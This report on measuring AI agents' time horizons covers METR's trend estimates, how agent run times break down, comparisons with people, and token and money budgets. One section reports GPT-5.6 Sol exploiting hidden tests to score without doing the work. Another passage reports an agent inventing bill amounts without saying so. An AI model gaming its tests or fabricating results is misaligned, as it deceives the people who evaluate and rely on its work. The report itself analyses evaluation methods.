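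The estimated doubling time depends on the trend line's start date. With TH1.1, METR found a doubling time of about 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. These figures predate the March correction, which would make the estimate for models since 2024 somewhat longer. Over a year, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, while one of four months multiplies it by 8.

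METR defends the straight line by noting that, up to March 2025, exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which speeds up without limit. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that small differences in the data could put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere, so the lack of slowing so far is weak evidence about where growth will stop.

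### The update of November 2026

The second revision came on 20 November 2026 in a report by Kinniment and colleagues, who warn in its title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Its new suite, TH2, contains the longer tasks. Citing The Information's account of the results, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

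At 40 hours of human time, that is more than three times the horizon of Opus 4.6. It is also earlier than Lee predicted. In April 2026, Lee assumed a doubling every six or seven months and expected week-long tasks some time in 2027.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold in a year, and from a working week to a working month of 167 hours in a little over seven months. This doubling time is slightly shorter than the four months Newsroom America gives for the original plot but longer than the 89 days METR found in January, so it is hardly evidence of a new acceleration.

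That projection depends on the estimated human times for the new tasks, which matter most for the newest models. If the newest horizons were twice as long as they should be and those from a year earlier were correct, the real doubling time would be just over five months, not the 3.6 months shown on the chart. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified made larger errors than this on short issues. The claim that horizons are still growing quickly is therefore better supported than the claim that they have reached a week.

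### When the agent cheats

A horizon also depends on what METR counts as a success. Each task comes with a program that scores the result, and an agent can sometimes get a good score without doing the work. METR looks for such runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs.

This affects the result only a little for most models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR caught Sol exploiting its tests more often than any other public model it had run in the same harness. Sol sometimes submitted intermediate answers to find out what the hidden tests contained. In one case it extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer.

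METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of the flagged runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that equals more than 16 months of progress, though both figures come from the same runs by the same model. The gap is wide because Sol was already near the limit of the suite. If the flagged runs count as failures, they provide many of the long-task failures that bring the fitted curve down. Without those failures, the curve stays high and reaches 50% far beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task.

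Counting the flagged runs as failures is right for an employer, who wants a program that works and doesn't just pass the tests. But it may understate what Sol can do, since Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving the runs out avoids that problem but may overstate the agent's ability, because agents may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, and those tasks would be removed. Counting the runs as successes is the hardest to defend, since human time is the time a person takes to do the work, and in these runs the agent has not done it.

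METR considered none of the three figures robust. The prompt, the wording of the task and the harness can all change how often an agent cheats. METR concluded from other benchmark results, supplied by OpenAI, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a horizon of 71 hours, and even harder with one of 270 hours.

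### Does ten times longer mean ten times harder?

Lee notes that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, because three hours is 5,400 times two seconds. That figure compares the lengths of the tasks, and how much harder a longer task is depends on the steepness of the success curve. With a steepness of 1.15, the odds of success on a task ten times longer are about 14 times lower. With a steepness of about 0.6, which the published horizons imply for Claude Opus 4.5, they are only about four times lower.

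The curve does at least assume that the rate is the same everywhere, so that a factor of ten always costs a given model the same. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the straight line in log human time with a spline, which is a smooth curve made of several pieces joined together:

$$\ln\frac{P_j(t)}{1-P_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *α* is the ability of model *j*, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. *f* can bend anywhere to fit the data, as long as difficulty never falls as human time rises. All the models share the same *f*, so a bend reflects something about the tasks rather than a quirk of one model.

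Over most of the range, *f* is close to a straight line, as METR assumes. But it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one.

Because difficulty barely rises across the flat stretch, a slight improvement in a model's capability can make its 50% horizon much longer. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten and look equally large on METR's chart. GPT-4's four-minute horizon falls in the flat stretch, as do those of several models that followed it, so some of the apparent progress of that period came from completing tasks that were longer but not much harder.

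The evidence for this is good but uneven. The spline predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from a few models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the corrected horizons for some of these models lie outside METR's confidence intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the flat stretch is no reason to doubt the horizon estimates of 3 hours for GPT-5 or 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

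It does not undo the upward trend either. In a more elaborate version of their analysis, Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of growing ability than of growing task length. The models have improved about as steadily as the chart suggests, but for those in the flat stretch, the number of minutes on the axis does not mean much.

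The relationship between time and difficulty could bend again at longer times. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no prior reason to expect tasks longer than 30 hours to follow the same line as shorter ones. If a month-long task is hardly more difficult for AI than a week-long one, a small improvement in the models could raise horizons from a week to a month. If difficulty rises more steeply there, the models could keep improving at the same pace while their horizons barely grew.

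## What makes up an agent's run time, and how it compares with human time

To estimate how long a customer will wait for an agent's work, we have to add up the times of the agent's steps, because a time horizon doesn't measure that wait. A step is one call to the model and any tool calls the model then makes.

### The parts of a run

At the start of a step, the request may wait in a queue until the provider's computers are free. The model then reads its input, which includes most of what has happened in the run so far, and writes its output one token at a time. After that, the tools run. The agent may also have to wait for a person, for example to approve a command, or for a rate limit, which is the provider's cap on how much a customer can use in a given period. The run time of *n* steps is therefore

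$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(q_k + r_k + \frac{o_k}{s} + w_k\right) + H + L$$

For step *k*, *q* is the time in the queue, *r* is the time to read the input, *o* is the number of output tokens, and *w* is the tool time. The serving speed *s* is in tokens per second, *H* is the total time spent waiting for people, and *L* is the total time spent waiting for rate limits.

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses a shorter version, with a single delay before the first token in place of *q* and *r*. For tool time, it multiplies each tool's duration by its number of calls and adds the results. This assumes that the tools run one after another. If an agent starts several at once, the tool time is the duration of the slowest one.

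The input can be very long. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The median step had about 119,000 tokens of earlier history and only 875 new ones. Providers store the results of earlier processing in a cache so that they don't have to process the whole history again, and 95.7% of all input tokens came from this cache. The cache expires after a while, so a developer who takes a long time to reply can also slow the next step. After a user message, 84.4% of the input came from the cache, compared with 97.5% after a tool result.

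When the cache works, writing takes up nearly all of the model's time. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 91.0% to 98.6% in tests with Gemma and Qwen, two families of models that anyone can download.

### The same output at three speeds

Suppose an agent writes 600,000 output tokens during a run and its tools take 40 minutes. If we ignore queues, reading and waits, the run time depends only on the serving speed.

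| Serving speed | Writing | Tools | Run time | Tools' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second | 200 minutes | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 17% |
| 200 tokens a second | 50 minutes | 40 minutes | 90 minutes | 44% |
| 1,000 tokens a second | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 50 minutes | 80% |

The three runs produce the same text and the same result, so the four-hour run is no more impressive than the 50-minute one. Serving the model 20 times as fast makes the run only 4.8 times as fast, because the tools take 40 minutes however fast the model is.

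### Retries and parallel agents

Retries lengthen a run without changing the task's human time. If the agent succeeds only on its third full attempt, the tokens and the tool time both triple, and a four-hour run becomes a 12-hour run.

Yuan and colleagues observed an extreme case in ADE-Bench, a set of data analysis tasks, where Gemma averaged 18 rounds of tool use per task when it could reason before acting and 109 when it could not. One run without reasoning reached 786 rounds. With reasoning off, the agent tried to edit files 2,757 times, and 95.4% of those attempts failed. It kept receiving error messages and trying again without recovering.

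Parallel agents can shorten a run, but only where parts of the work don't depend on each other. The run time is then the time taken by the slowest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Suppose a task takes one agent four hours at 50 tokens a second. If one agent does the first fifth (planning) and the last fifth (merging and testing), and three agents share the middle three fifths equally, each of the three stages takes 48 minutes and the whole run takes 2 hours 24 minutes.

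If one of the three agents has to redo its share, merging can't start for another 48 minutes, even though the other two have finished.

| Arrangement | At 50 tokens a second | At 200 | At 1,000 | Agent-hours at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, succeeds at once | 4 hours | 90 minutes | 50 minutes | 4 |
| One agent, succeeds at the third attempt | 12 hours | 4.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 12 |
| Three agents share the middle | 2 hours 24 minutes | 54 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 |
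| Three agents, one redoes its share | 3 hours 12 minutes | 72 minutes | 40 minutes | 4.8 |

At 50 tokens a second, the run would take at least 96 minutes no matter how many agents were added, because planning and merging take that long. The example also underestimates the team's run time, since real agents would use extra tokens to read each other's work.

### How agents divide their time in practice

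In the developers' sessions, the agent took an average of 4.3 minutes to answer a request. Tools accounted for about 60% of that time and the model for about 41%. The medians were much lower, at 28.8 seconds for the model and 0.3 seconds for tools, because a few slow tool calls, such as long test runs, raised the averages. Tool calls of more than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of tool time. A model 20 times as fast would therefore make most requests feel much quicker, but would only cut the average from 4.3 minutes to about 2.6.

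Other measurements give different proportions. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had a fixed amount of time and spent most of it executing tools. *SPORK* (2026) covers web research and simulated company databases. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), 144 tasks took an average of 5.8 minutes with a Haiku model and 10.8 with a GLM model.

| Source | Work | Tools' share of run time |
|---|---|---|
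| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | runs with a fixed time limit | 54% to 73% |
| Zhu and colleagues | developers' daily coding | about 60% |
| *SPORK* | searching and browsing the web | 37% |
| *AgentCgroup* | short tasks, without start-up time | 20% (Haiku), 35% (GLM) |
| Yuan and colleagues | general questions that need web access | up to 29% |
| *SPORK* | general questions that need web access | 19% |
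| *SPORK* | simulated company databases | 16% |

The kind of work explains part of this range, since a database query finishes much faster than a long test suite. Serving speed also matters. In the worked example, faster serving raised the tools' share from 17% to 80%, although the tools did the same work. A share measured on one provider's computers may therefore not hold on another's. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In *AgentCgroup*, the tools' share ranged from 0% to 86% across tasks.

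What counts as tool time is not always clear. Yuan and colleagues treat a subagent, an extra agent that the main one starts, as a tool call, so their tool time can include the time another model spends writing. Tool time can also include waiting for people. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user a question, and the tool's duration includes the time until the user answers. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues compared the time from a tool request to its result with the time the tool reported running. They found a gap of 18.6% and suspect that some of it came from commands waiting for approval.

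When the clock starts matters most for short runs. In *AgentCgroup*, preparing the sealed environment and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that times agents operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, excludes such preparation by starting the clock when the agent receives its instructions.

A session can last much longer than the agent's work. The average session in Zhu and colleagues' data stayed open for 8.2 hours, but the model ran for 16 minutes and the tools for 24 minutes. Most of the remaining time was spent waiting for the developer's next message.

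### Serving speeds in 2026

Zhu and colleagues measured a median of 46.8 tokens a second for Claude models and 33.9 for the models in Codex, including the delay before the first token. Without that delay, the median for Codex's models was 61.3. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured about 80 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* reports 127 for a smaller Qwen model. The 1,000 tokens a second in the worked example is far above all of these.

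Long runs also tend to slow down as their history builds up. As the input to Codex grew from about 12,000 to 185,000 tokens, its median writing speed fell from about 74 to 55 tokens a second, and the delay before the first token rose from about 1.5 to 2.9 seconds.

The delay before the first token matters because agents write little at each step. A Codex step produced an average of 415 tokens, so 600,000 tokens would take about 1,450 steps. At a typical delay of 3.1 seconds per step, that adds 75 minutes to every run in the worked example. The slowest run would take 5 hours 15 minutes and the fastest 2 hours 5 minutes. If the delay stays the same, serving the model 20 times as fast makes the run only 2.5 times as fast. A customer who pays extra for faster serving should therefore check whether it also shortens the delay.

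For agents that operate a computer through the screen, serving speed matters even less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, wrote an average of 1,579 tokens per task in *cua-speedrun* and took 90 seconds. That is fewer than 18 tokens per second, because much of the time goes into sending screenshots, waiting for the model to respond and carrying out mouse clicks. Reducing the number of steps helps more. At its highest setting, Astra took 183 seconds per task when it had to send actions one by one, but 127 seconds when it could send several at once, with the same score.

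Speeding up one part of a run can make the whole run slower. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection between agent and desktop, which cut the time spent processing actions and screenshots from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. But Astra's run time rose from 90 to 99 seconds. The screenshots now often arrived before the program had reacted to a click, so the expected window was missing and the agent had to take another screenshot.

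More reasoning can shorten an agent's run time. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium, it wrote more than twice as many tokens, but its average run time fell from 492 to 268 seconds. It needed 32.5 model calls instead of 56 because it made fewer failed attempts at actions such as typing text into a spreadsheet.

### What fills human time

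A person doing the same task spends time reading instructions and code, looking things up, thinking, typing, and testing the result. If a repair requires 2,000 words of new code and documentation, a person typing 40 words a minute needs 50 minutes to type them. A model that generates 50 tokens a second, at about four tokens for every three words, writes them in less than a minute.

According to METR, AI agents are typically "several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully". METR attributes much of this speed difference to agents taking fewer actions. Agents have less to look up, and they can often write a working program in one go, while a person writes some of it, tries it out and makes changes. Many agents also write code much faster than a software engineer can.

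The advantage is smaller than the typing example suggests, because models also take time to reason. In the developers' sessions, about 41% of the tokens that Codex's models wrote were reasoning. A test that takes an hour to run also takes an hour whether a person or an agent runs it.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares recordings of people and agents doing the same office tasks. People took an average of 981 actions per task, and agents took 34. These counts exaggerate the difference, because typing a short phrase counts as one action for a person, while an agent can write a whole file in one. People made slides in PowerPoint and edited tables in Excel, checking the result on the screen as they went, while agents wrote programs to do almost everything, even to design a logo.

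People spent some of their time making a better product, so an agent that finishes sooner may have done less. When asked to design a company's web page, two of the three people made one that also worked on phones and tablets, while every agent's page worked only on a laptop.

### Why METR publishes no exact run times

METR's reason is that run times vary greatly with the provider and the set-up, and other researchers' measurements support this. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran three agents on the same 222 tasks without a time limit. The median run time was 13 minutes for Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, 10 minutes for GPT-6 Astra in Codex and 6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

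In an earlier test, agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and its programs passed 65% of the hidden tests, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and its programs passed 61%. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore ran almost five times as long for a slightly better result. If METR had published both run times next to its time horizons, readers might well have taken the slower agent for the more capable one.

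The harness alone can change the run time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko moved Fable 5.1 from Claude Code to Codex, its runs typically took 1.7 times as long. They had asked the agent to work for a set time in these runs, so the figure may not apply to ordinary use. On the exam questions among the tasks, the model wrote tokens at the same speed in both harnesses, but in Codex it wrote 1.6 times as many and answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

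In *cua-speedrun*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort took 74 seconds per task when the researchers connected to it directly and 145 seconds through the Codex harness. It scored higher through Codex, 76% compared with 62%. At medium effort, it was both slower and less accurate through Codex. No fixed correction for the harness would therefore work, even for a single model.

Run times also go out of date, because a provider can change its speed without changing the model. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that their figures reflect the providers' speeds at the time of testing. Such changes do not affect METR's human times.

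### People and agents on the same tasks

The most direct comparison is the study by Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford. They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. For each task, they hired three people with relevant experience through the freelance platform Upwork, 48 in total. They gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

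The agents took 88.6% less time than the people, which makes them almost nine times as fast. The abstract describes a similar figure as "88.3% faster", which a reader could misread as almost twice as fast.

The agents' work was much worse, with success rates 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. One agent could not read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. A run like this is fast partly because the agent skipped the difficult part of the task.

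Wang and colleagues also compared times on only the tasks that both the people and the agents completed. The agents still took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast, so failed runs do not explain the result. However, the people were allowed to use AI tools and did so in about a quarter of their recordings, so the comparison is not strictly between AI and people working without it. The agent results are also dated, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are several generations old and their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

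Early results suggested that agents operating a computer through the screen were slower than people. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) recorded how a person would do each task in OSWorld, a set of everyday desktop tasks, and found that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. In a separate timing of two agents on 39 tasks, calls to the model took up most of the time. Aggarwal and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agents took longer than people, but the comparison between people and agents counts steps, so it doesn't measure how many times slower the agents were.

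These results are also out of date. Astra now scores 91% on a selection of OSWorld tasks, compared with a human reference score of 72%, and takes an average of 90 seconds per task. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, it scores 75% at its high setting and takes about 15 minutes per task. People take a median of about 1.6 hours per task on that benchmark, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

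The median human time for all 108 tasks is 1.6 hours, and Astra's average for 52 of them is 15 minutes, which suggests that Astra works about six times as fast as a person. This is a rough estimate, because nobody timed both on the same selection of tasks. Astra's average also includes failed runs, and its 75% score includes partial credit, so it fully completed fewer than 75% of the tasks. The estimate would still have to be wrong by a factor of six for Astra to be as slow as a person, so Astra is almost certainly faster, whereas in 2025 people were faster than agents.

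### Failures and checking

A speed ratio divides the human time for a task by the agent's run time. Researchers usually calculate it only for tasks that the agent completes, as METR does when it calls agents several times faster than humans. This is a sensible measure of an agent's speed, but it overstates how much time the agent saves, because somebody still has to do the tasks it fails.

Suppose the shop owner has ten repairs, each with a human time of four hours. An agent completes five of them in 30 minutes each, eight times as fast as the programmer. It spends two hours on each of the other five but fails, so the programmer has to do them herself. If the agent and the programmer never work at the same time, the job takes 32.5 hours, with 12.5 for the agent and 20 for the programmer. The programmer alone would need 40 hours, so the speedup is about 1.2 for the whole job, compared with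 8 for the repairs the agent completed.

METR's human times also leave out the baseliners' failed attempts, so a ratio that uses these times compares successful human attempts with successful agent attempts. Including failures on both sides could move the ratio in either direction. It could even make agents look faster, because some agents give up early, as Wang and colleagues point out.

The ratio also leaves out the time people spend checking the agent's work. If the programmer needs half an hour to check each of the ten results, the total rises to 37.5 hours, and the ratio for the whole job falls to less than 1.1. The owner would get the repairs only slightly sooner, but the agent may still be worth using because the programmer works 25 hours instead of 40.

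Among the people Wang and colleagues hired, those who used AI to help with single steps worked 24.3% faster than people who used no AI, while those who left the whole task to AI worked 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and correcting its output. The group that left the whole task to AI may also have been less skilled to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

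Dividing the work differently can recover some of the speed. In one data analysis task, the agent Manus got stuck looking for the right files. When a person found the files first, the agent completed the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone. If this means 68.7% less time, the work went about three times as fast, well below the study's average of 8.5 times. One example doesn't show how often this would help.

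### Why run time cannot stand in for human time

We can't convert run time to human time with a single multiplier for all agents, because agents take different amounts of time on the same tasks. When rebuilding programs from scratch, Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 85 minutes and GPT-5.5 took 17.5. If we assumed that both were eight times as fast as people, we would get a human time of more than 11 hours from the first and 2 hours 20 minutes from the second, for the same tasks.

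The ratio between human time and agent run time depends on the task as well as the agent, so a separate ratio for each agent would not solve the problem. Take two tasks that each need four hours of human time and 20,000 output tokens from an agent. The first also requires 10 minutes of running programs, and the second requires a three-hour simulation. At 50 tokens a second, the agent writes for just under 7 minutes in both cases. It finishes the first task in about 17 minutes, 14 times as fast as a person, and the second in just over three hours, only 1.3 times as fast.

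Judged by run time alone, the second task would look 11 times as long as the first. Faster serving would increase the error. At 1,000 tokens a second, the first run would take just over 10 minutes and the second still more than three hours, making the second task look almost 18 times as long. If the agent finished the first task early and then sat idle with the clock running, its run time would be an even worse measure of the four hours the task takes a person.

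## Time, token and money budgets

When a person and an agent are compared on a task with no natural end, such as making a program more efficient, both need a limit. It can be set in hours, tokens or money, and the choice can determine which does better.

Suppose the shop owner wants the reordering program to waste less stock. A programmer who charges $100 an hour cuts waste by 1% for each hour she works. A fast agent cuts it by 1.5% an hour, and each hour uses 4 million tokens and costs $200, including computer rental for simulations. A slow agent cuts it by 0.4% an hour, and each hour uses half a million tokens and costs $50.

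| Limit for each | Programmer | Fast agent | Slow agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2% | 3% | 0.8% | fast agent |
| 1 million tokens | – | 0.4% | 0.8% | slow agent |
| $200 | 2% | 1.5% | 1.6% | programmer |

The programmer has no entry in the second row because people don't use tokens, so a token limit can only be used to compare agents. The example also assumes that the programmer and the agents improve at a steady rate. Agents often make most of their gains early, so the comparison depends on the size of the budget as well as its unit.

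### Equal hours on RE-Bench

Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR designed RE-Bench (2024) to compare people and agents given equal time. Its seven research-engineering tasks include speeding up a program for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) and repairing a damaged language model. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, people and agents had the same GPU hours and scoring functions. Experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The agents ran on OpenAI's o1-preview or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

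The AI institute Stanford HAI reports that the best agents scored four times as high as human experts with two hours per task. Wijk and colleagues found that people scored slightly higher than the agents at eight hours. At 32 hours, people scored twice as high as the agents.

The researchers divided each agent's 32-hour budget among independent attempts and kept only the best result. An agent could make 64 half-hour attempts, for example, and short attempts suited some of these agents better than long ones. The 32 hours of human work were also a total, made up of eight-hour expert attempts, so the human score is the best of four attempts.

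If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of reaching a certain score, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts reaches it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an agent has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, 64 attempts give it a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The real gain is smaller, because an agent's attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Someone also has to find the best attempt. This is easy on RE-Bench, where every solution gets a numerical score, but a shop owner with 64 versions of a program would have to test them all.

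"32 hours of work" is therefore accurate only as a count of agent-hours. The 64 attempts could run in parallel and finish in half an hour, and none could build on what another had learned. The human score is likewise based on four separate working days, so RE-Bench doesn't measure how well humans or agents handle a single 32-hour task.

*PaperBench* (2025), in which agents replicate published AI research, comes closer to testing this. It extended a run of OpenAI's o1 to 36 hours and compared it with machine learning PhD students and graduates. The agent led at first, but people overtook it after 24 hours. Human scores rose slowly in the early hours, perhaps because people were still trying to understand the paper they were replicating.

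In *PaperBench*, three people attempted each paper and only the one who was ahead after a week continued, which favoured the humans in the comparison. Their hours also included experiments that ran overnight while nobody was working, so 24 recorded hours may include far fewer hours of labour.

Both comparisons used models from 2024. For newer models, METR's time horizons reflect only whether an agent reaches the eight-hour pass mark on RE-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, should reach it somewhat more than half the time, but that doesn't show whether people would do better than the model given 32 hours. In July 2026, METR (2026) still described agents as better than people at low budgets and worse at high ones, but its examples were these same two benchmarks.

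### Time allowed and time used

Some agents score much higher with a longer time limit. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write new tasks for other AI models. Their low scores with a 45-minute limit could have meant that they were weak or that they had too little time. When the researchers gave one agent, kimi-k3, three hours, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541.

In other settings, agents gain little from extra hours. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents working on AI research problems typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent most of the remaining time on retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 135 submissions by nine agents on open research problems and found no evidence that longer runs gave better results. The slowest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, had a median run time of 19.5 hours and one of the lowest scores on the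 criteria specific to each research direction.

*AutoDataBench* gave the same agent more time on the same tasks, so it is better evidence about time limits than *Into the Unknown*, which compared runs that happened to differ in length. An agent may run longer because the problem is harder.

Agents may also leave much of their time unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes one agent that declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Another ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never revised its approach after that, although it had 110 hours left.

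The limit can change how an agent works from the start. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave a machine learning agent instructions that differed only in the stated time limit and the reminders of the time left. The agent's performance after the same number of hours varied significantly with the stated limit. Its results two hours into a longer run therefore may not show what it would have done with a two-hour limit. The same is true of people. RE-Bench's experts were planning for eight hours, so their scores after two hours probably understate what they could have done with a two-hour deadline.

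### Token limits and measured horizons

To measure time horizons, METR gives each model enough tokens for its success rate to level off, rather than equal hours. METR (2026) describes this as measuring the score at a "practical plateau". Plotting success against tokens spent shows whether the curve has flattened.

A model can be making progress while its curve is flat. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points to METR's chart for GPT-5, where some curves jump at the very end. He explains that some models don't answer until the last available moment, so they must have been making progress before the jump. METR originally published the chart to show that it might have stopped GPT-5 too early.

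The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much the limit matters on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives 80% time horizons under two limits:

| Model | Limit of 2.5 million tokens | Limit of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The frontier at the time | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

Both columns show the same two models. The stronger one gained slightly more from the larger limit, a factor of seven compared with six, so the limit also affects estimates of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger limit, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

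A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs rises with human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The token counts in its examples rise much faster, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so these examples must be very rough.

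Token limits clearly affect results on long tasks. No model completed The Last Ones, a test that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI's earlier work with the company Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

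A limit of 2.5 million tokens may allow little work if it counts the history that a model rereads at every step. The median step in the developers' sessions described earlier would then use about 120,000 tokens, so 2.5 million tokens would cover about 21 such steps, and 50 million would cover about 420.

AISI uses the low limit because, without it, the models succeed so often on its narrow cyber tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models, but it understates what they can do, most of all for newer models.

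These results may not carry over to other kinds of work. More tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare questions, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. AISI also noted that METR's results suggested the gains might not continue for all software tasks.

### Equal money: METR's expenditure horizon

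Money can put a person's wages, a model's tokens and the rent for computers on one scale. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent gives more for the money, and above it the person does. If *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) is the agent's improvement after spending *x* dollars and *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) is the person's, the expenditure horizon is

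$$x^* = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

In words, it is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as the person.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

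To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These had taken about 142 hours and added up to a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record. Its estimates for the six records were too low, so METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58 and got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

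People could have spent much more time on the records than METR counted. One contributor said he had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them, which METR didn't include. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that METR counted for the six records.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a March 2026 record with a training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and experiments. The harness prompted the agents to keep going because they often declare a task complete before trying very hard.

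Many of the reported gains were noise, because a program's run time varies slightly from run to run. METR checked each reported gain by rerunning the solution at least 40 times. The reruns showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their expenditure horizon is $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a final improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with about 1%.

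Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 equals 22 hours of human labour at the wage METR uses, although its run could last five days. METR considers this conversion awkward because experiments made up about 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, and an experiment has no natural equivalent in human hours.

METR thinks its harness wasted money on experiments, but a cheaper one would hardly have changed the result. If Opus 4.8 had achieved its 1.5% improvement without spending anything, a person would still have caught up after spending $3,750. An agent has to find more improvements to get a much longer horizon.

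Running the same agent again may not help either. METR attributes this to agents being able to find only certain kinds of improvement. After the first run finds those, a second has less left to find, while people can continue with other kinds of ideas. The speedrun's maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs", although he liked a few. He would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup, and counting only that share would lower the model's horizon to at most $2,250.

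The assumed cost of human work affects the result much more than the harness does:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR expects the improvement at the crossing point to be more stable than the dollar figure. For Opus 4.8, dividing each horizon by the cost of 1% gives improvements of 1.44% in the last row, 1.32% in the middle row and 0.12% in the first. METR's expectation holds if human work costs more than it assumed, but not if it costs much less. The two models also switch order in the first row. METR calls its human cost estimate highly uncertain, so these horizons can't be given much more precisely than "a few thousand dollars".

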